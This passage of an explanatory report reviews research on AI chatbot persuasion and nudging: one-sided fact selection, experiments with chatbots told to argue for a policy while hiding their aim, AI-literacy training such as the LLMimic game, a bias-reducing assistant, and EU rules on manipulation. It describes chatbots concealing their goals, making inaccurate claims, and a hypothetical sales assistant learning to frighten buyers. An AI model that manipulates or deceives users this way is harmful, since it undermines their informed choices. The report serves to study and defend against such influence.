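where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k facts from n. A user who thinks the five facts are a fair sample will conclude that Unlimited is probably much better. A user who knows that the assistant is trying to sell Unlimited learns only that at least five facts favour it, which could be true of a bad plan. Both users hear the same facts, but only the one who misjudges how the assistant chose them is misled.

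This kind of mistake may explain some, but probably not all, of the persuasion in the political experiments. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many still changed their views. Some may have learned something useful, since a voter who has never heard of a candidate's housing policy can reasonably respond to a description of it, even from a biased source. Others may have known about the bias but not allowed for it enough.

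The number of claims could also be a psychological tactic. Someone who can't check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat may be impressed that there are so many. Consistent with this, GPT-4o was most persuasive with the information prompt, even though more than a third of the claims it made with that prompt were inaccurate. Rational persuasion is supposed to succeed only if the reasons survive scrutiny, and many of these claims would not have survived it.

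The objection doesn't apply to equivalence framing, anchoring or defaults, where the facts can stay the same. Emphasis framing is harder to separate from information, but the phone company could still test it. It could give every user the same eight facts in favour of Unlimited, and tell half of them that the assistant had left out eight facts in favour of Basic. If far fewer of the users who were told this bought Unlimited, the selection of facts had been misleading people. A third group could hear eight true but irrelevant facts, such as the year the company was founded. If they too bought Unlimited more often than users who heard no facts, the number of claims would be persuading people, whatever the claims were about.

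## Whether disclosure, warnings and bias-reducing assistants protect users

Telling users about steering, teaching them how chatbots persuade, or giving them their own bias-reducing assistant might help them resist it. Researchers have tested all three defences, with mixed results. European law already requires some disclosure and bans the most harmful manipulation.

### Announcing a nudge

In 2009, the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges "work best in the dark", but also that most are acceptable only if people can detect them when they wish. If both claims are true, a designer has to choose between making a nudge effective and respecting the people it influences.

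*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Each experiment tested the same nudge with and without a message disclosing it. People followed the disclosed nudge slightly more often (g = 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no detectable effect on how they judged the nudge, such as how much they felt it threatened their freedom or how much they trusted its source.

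This is weak evidence that disclosure strengthens nudges. Two corrections for publication bias lowered the average to −0.09 and −0.04, while another raised it to 0.40. Preregistered tests averaged only 0.04. Some disclosures also asked people to help the researchers, which is a separate reason to comply. Bruns and colleagues found no significant difference between announced and hidden nudges when they used only experiments that included a group without a nudge. The safest conclusion is that disclosure usually doesn't weaken a nudge much, so there is little support for the idea that nudges must be hidden to work.

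That conclusion mainly concerns defaults, which account for 103 of the 117 effects. Nearly all the experiments took place online or in a laboratory, with little at stake. A default can also keep influencing users after it is disclosed, because its effect need not depend on secrecy. If a phone company writes "We've preselected Unlimited because it suits most heavy users", switching to Basic takes as much effort as before, and the message may make the default sound more like advice.

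### Disclosure in a conversation

On a form, a notice that a plan was preselected can reveal the whole technique. A chatbot spreads its persuasion over many turns, so an opening notice such as "This assistant may promote some plans" doesn't tell the user which of the next 20 sentences to discount. But disclosure could matter more in a chat than on a form, because users who know a chatbot's purpose can allow for the one-sided facts it gives them.

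Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure with 1,500 British adults. Each discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for it with facts and hide that goal. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card and a permanent banner saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

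Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure and by 13.1 with the AI label, but by only 6.3 when people could read the instructions. The label probably failed because at least 98% of each group, even the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI.

Disclosing the chatbot's intent may have removed more than half of its persuasive effect. The experiment had no control group without persuasion, so some of the rise in ratings may have happened anyway. If 2 points of the rise in each group had nothing to do with the chatbot's arguments, the effect without disclosure was 10.6 points rather than 12.6, and disclosure cut it to 4.3, or by about 60%. But this may overstate the reduction, because people who had just read that a chatbot was meant to change their minds may have been reluctant to admit that it had.

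Because the card revealed the chatbot's position, method and secrecy together, the experiment can't show which mattered. A more general warning may be enough. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate them cut political persuasion by about half, without significantly reducing their trust in generative AI.

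The evidence from commercial chats is less encouraging. Salvi and colleagues found no clear effect of a "Sponsored" label and a warning, and Greubel and colleagues found no clear effect when investors knew that a chatbot belonged to their bank. Both estimates were imprecise, and the disclosures revealed a commercial interest but not the chatbot's instructions. The phone company could test a stronger disclosure by showing half its users a line such as "This assistant has instructions to sell Unlimited and play down Basic."

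In the policy experiment, people who read the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so a campaign would have little reason to disclose its instructions voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company could describe its chatbot's purpose misleadingly, so they recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit. The effect of disclosure may fade as people get used to the notices.

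### Teaching people how language models work

Training could protect people from chatbots that disclose nothing. The idea resembles inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. He proposed that people who practise against weak versions of an argument resist stronger versions later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. Viewers became better at recognising manipulative content, but people may still be persuaded by a technique they recognise.

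In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model, and measured what people did after this training. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers, and finally choose whichever of two replies earns a higher reward. Some of the examples show how a model learns to use emotional appeals or tailor a message to its reader.

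The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play LLMimic or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then met a GPT-4o chatbot in one of three scenarios:

- The chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children.
- The chatbot tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause.
- The chatbot helped the person to choose a New York hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured".

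People who had played LLMimic had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99). The share of people who gave in would fall by less than 42%. For example, if half of an untrained group gave in, about 37% of a trained group would. The confidence interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no effect. Participants also knew that nobody would take their money, so the result may not carry over to real payments.

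The training reduced persuasion in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, so it seems to have made people more resistant in general rather than better at spotting bad requests. Fan and colleagues see some signs of discernment because, among those who agreed to pay, trained people gave more to charity than untrained people ($71.81 versus $62.45) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43.18 versus $60.82). But the training also affected who agreed to pay, so these groups are not comparable, and only 11 untrained people paid the chatbot without a cause.

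It is unclear why the game worked. Players rated their knowledge of AI more highly afterwards, but neither this knowledge nor their trust in AI predicted whether they gave in. The game may have worked mainly as a long warning that chatbots can manipulate people. To find out, researchers would have to compare it with a one-sentence warning and test people again weeks later. If the short warning worked as well, it would be a far cheaper alternative.

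### An assistant that helps people avoid biases

A user could also get help from a chatbot that has nothing to sell. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that began as the British government's nudge unit, tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four tasks designed to produce well-known biases:

- **Decoy effect:** People chose between a $59 online magazine subscription and a $125 subscription with both print and online access. Half also saw a decoy, print alone for $125, which makes the $125 bundle look like a bargain.
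- **Sunk costs:** People had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and then a library offered a better room for free. They had already paid either $30 or $300 for the hotel, which they couldn't get back.
- **Outcome bias:** Taxi drivers had taken the route that was less often late, and their passenger had either caught or missed a flight. They chose a route for the next trip.
- **Anchoring:** People said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000. They then estimated it.

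One group had no assistant. Another could ask a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash for help. A third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. The last group had to use a version that asked questions to prompt reflection instead of giving answers. The table shows the size of each bias, calculated from BIT's regressions. For the decoy, bias size is the fall in the share of participants choosing the online subscription.

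| Bias | No assistant | Optional help | Required help | Required reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy effect | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Sunk costs | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring (gap between median estimates) | 23,600 | 9,600 | 800 | 19,600 |

Required help significantly reduced every bias except the decoy effect, which it tripled. Optional help clearly reduced only anchoring. Prompting people to reflect did not clearly reduce any of these biases, although it made people's answers more consistent in a separate pair of moral dilemmas.

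Required help from the assistant greatly reduced the anchoring effect, probably because the assistant just told people the answer. Without help, the median estimates of births were roughly 600 after the low anchor and 24,000 after the high one. With required help, they were about 8,800 and 9,700, close to the true figure of 9,900. An assistant can look up the number of births, but there is no official figure for how much a customer should pay for unlimited data.

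The decoy result shows how an assistant can identify a bias and still make it worse. When BIT tried out the chatbot, the chatbot sometimes pointed out that the decoy pushed people towards the bundle, then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice. The bundle is clearly better than print alone at the same price, but not necessarily better than the cheap online subscription. Without the decoy, the chatbot sometimes warned that the $125 price was a trick, which sent people towards the cheaper option. Both pieces of advice widened the gap BIT was measuring between choices made with and without the decoy.

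BIT then took the assistant away and gave everyone a new decoy task about gym classes and a new sunk-cost task about a cinema ticket. The groups did not differ significantly on these tasks, so people seem to have used the assistant's advice without learning the principle behind it.

Uneven dropout makes all these results less certain. Among people who started, 94% of those without an assistant finished, compared with 70% of those with required help and 65% of those with required reflection. The people who stayed may have been more patient or keener on AI. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, dropout could greatly weaken or reverse some results, including those for anchoring. The assistant also had no commercial goal, so the experiment doesn't show what a seller's own "helpful" assistant would do.

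### Resistance to pressure

People may also protect themselves without any help. Reactance, the resistance people show when they feel pushed, can make them stick to their original plan, and it depends partly on how the message is worded. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 Americans to imagine being about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. A chatbot then tried to correct them in one of three styles.

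The direct chatbot gave orders ("You should not buy a new larger television"). The polite one made suggestions and sometimes said it respected the person's choice. The third hesitated and seemed to let a criticism slip before correcting itself. In this style, the phone assistant might write, "So you want the overpriced, um, I mean, the bigger plan?" Participants rated the messages on seven-point scales and described whether they would change their plans.

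| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness | Would change plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Slips and hesitation | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 22% |

One participant wanted to keep watching television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that the chatbot was right. The polite chatbot provoked less anger and persuaded more people, though some found it boring. The decisions were hypothetical, and the test of people's intentions treated each person's two answers as independent, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

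The result suggests that reactance protects people mainly from clumsy persuasion. All three chatbots pushed towards the same behaviour, but people felt less pressure from the polite one. Cox and colleagues also describe earlier research by Carpenter and Pascual, in which telling people they were free to refuse made them more likely to comply. A phone company could therefore sell more Unlimited plans by adding "but it's entirely up to you" to its pitch.

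Feeling manipulated doesn't always lead to resistance. In Rüger and colleagues' shipping study, students felt more guided by social proof than by a default, yet they leaned further towards the option that social proof promoted. People can also resist without getting angry. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, those who read the chatbot's instructions argued back more in their heads, but their anger didn't rise significantly.

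### The ethics of hidden influence

Defenders of nudging point out that an assistant has to name one plan first and that even a random order would influence people, so a company might as well pick an order that helps users get what they want. Someone who always forgets to cancel free trials may be grateful for an assistant that cancels them by default. According to Bruns and colleagues, solid majorities of Europeans and Americans support nudges, although they prefer open ones to hidden ones.

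Critics reply that a good outcome doesn't make hidden influence acceptable. Suppose the phone assistant infers that a user overspends when tired, and quietly stops mentioning Unlimited after 10 p.m. The user saves $25 a month and would probably approve. But the user never agreed to this and can't correct the assistant if it is wrong. The user would also be no more likely to notice if the company later set the assistant to mention only Unlimited after 10 p.m.

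This objection is stronger for chatbots than for forms because chatbots can adapt to each user. Bovens wanted a nudge to be open enough that "everyone can unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so". A customer would spot a ticked box on a form, but in a chat they see only their own conversation and can't tell what the assistant would have written to someone less anxious or better informed. Even if some influence is unavoidable, a company doesn't have to order the options according to each user's weaknesses.

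The two sides could agree on an assistant that follows goals the user has set and explains how it steers them. Disclosure research suggests that such openness does little to weaken defaults. It may weaken persuasive conversations much more, and a health service that disclosed its chatbot's aim might lose half of its influence. Defenders can fairly say that some people would then miss out on good advice, while critics can say that a service has no right to influence that disappears once people know about it. Deciding whether the loss is acceptable requires a value judgment as well as experiments to measure it.

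### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation by AI. It covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or subliminal ones, which people can't consciously perceive. It also covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

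A system that uses such a technique breaks the rule only if it also materially distorts someone's behaviour, and that distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. For manipulative techniques, material distortion means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they wouldn't otherwise have taken. According to FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. If a company rewarded its assistant for sales and the assistant learned to frighten people into buying, the company couldn't escape the ban just by showing that nobody had planned this.

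Here is how the conditions would probably apply to some sales tactics:

| Practice | Manipulative or deceptive technique? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming Unlimited first | Probably not | Unlikely |
| Mentioning only facts that favour Unlimited | Arguable | Unlikely |
| Inventing a deadline to sell Unlimited | Yes | Unlikely for most users |
| Lying to sell a ruinous loan to someone in debt | Yes | Likely |

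Most commercial nudging therefore probably falls outside Article 5. A user who overpays by $25 a month loses $300 a year, which is hardly significant harm for most people. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. A regulator might argue that small losses add up across millions of customers, since Article 5 mentions harm to groups, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

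The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) offer official advice on these conditions. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025, and the final version dates from July. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the draft was not binding, so the guidelines can help companies and regulators interpret the Act but don't settle disputed cases.

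Ordinary sales chatbots are more likely to come under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. Essentially the same disclosure made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The label still prevents a chatbot from being passed off as a person, but it doesn't show users what the chatbot is meant to sell.

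### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law covers many tactics that Article 5 doesn't. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans inventing a deadline to rush people into buying, whether a person or a machine does it. The ban applies even if the harm isn't significant. The Consumer Rights Directive lets customers reclaim money for extras that a seller added through a preselected option. If the phone assistant added insurance to an order unless the user objected, the user could get the payment back.

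On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with rules that apply directly in every member state. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A similar ban already applies to online platforms, but this one would cover every trader with an online interface. The proposal would also let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for certain widespread infringements.

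An annex would list designs that are always illegal. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of falsely claiming that a product is almost sold out. Such a list suits fixed designs better than free conversation. A regulator can take a screenshot of a false stock warning, but it might have to compare thousands of chats to show that an assistant gives Basic flatter descriptions than Unlimited. It is also unclear how far a ban on manipulative "interfaces" covers an assistant's choice of words and facts.

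The headline of Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* lists AI agents that shop for their users among the things the proposed Digital Fairness Act regulates. But Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say that whether the proposal protects consumers well where AI agents are involved still needs careful study. The proposal also leaves out a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, an idea from the Commission's own impact assessment.

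The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could still change any of this. Under the current draft, the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, so they can't protect anyone before December 2027.
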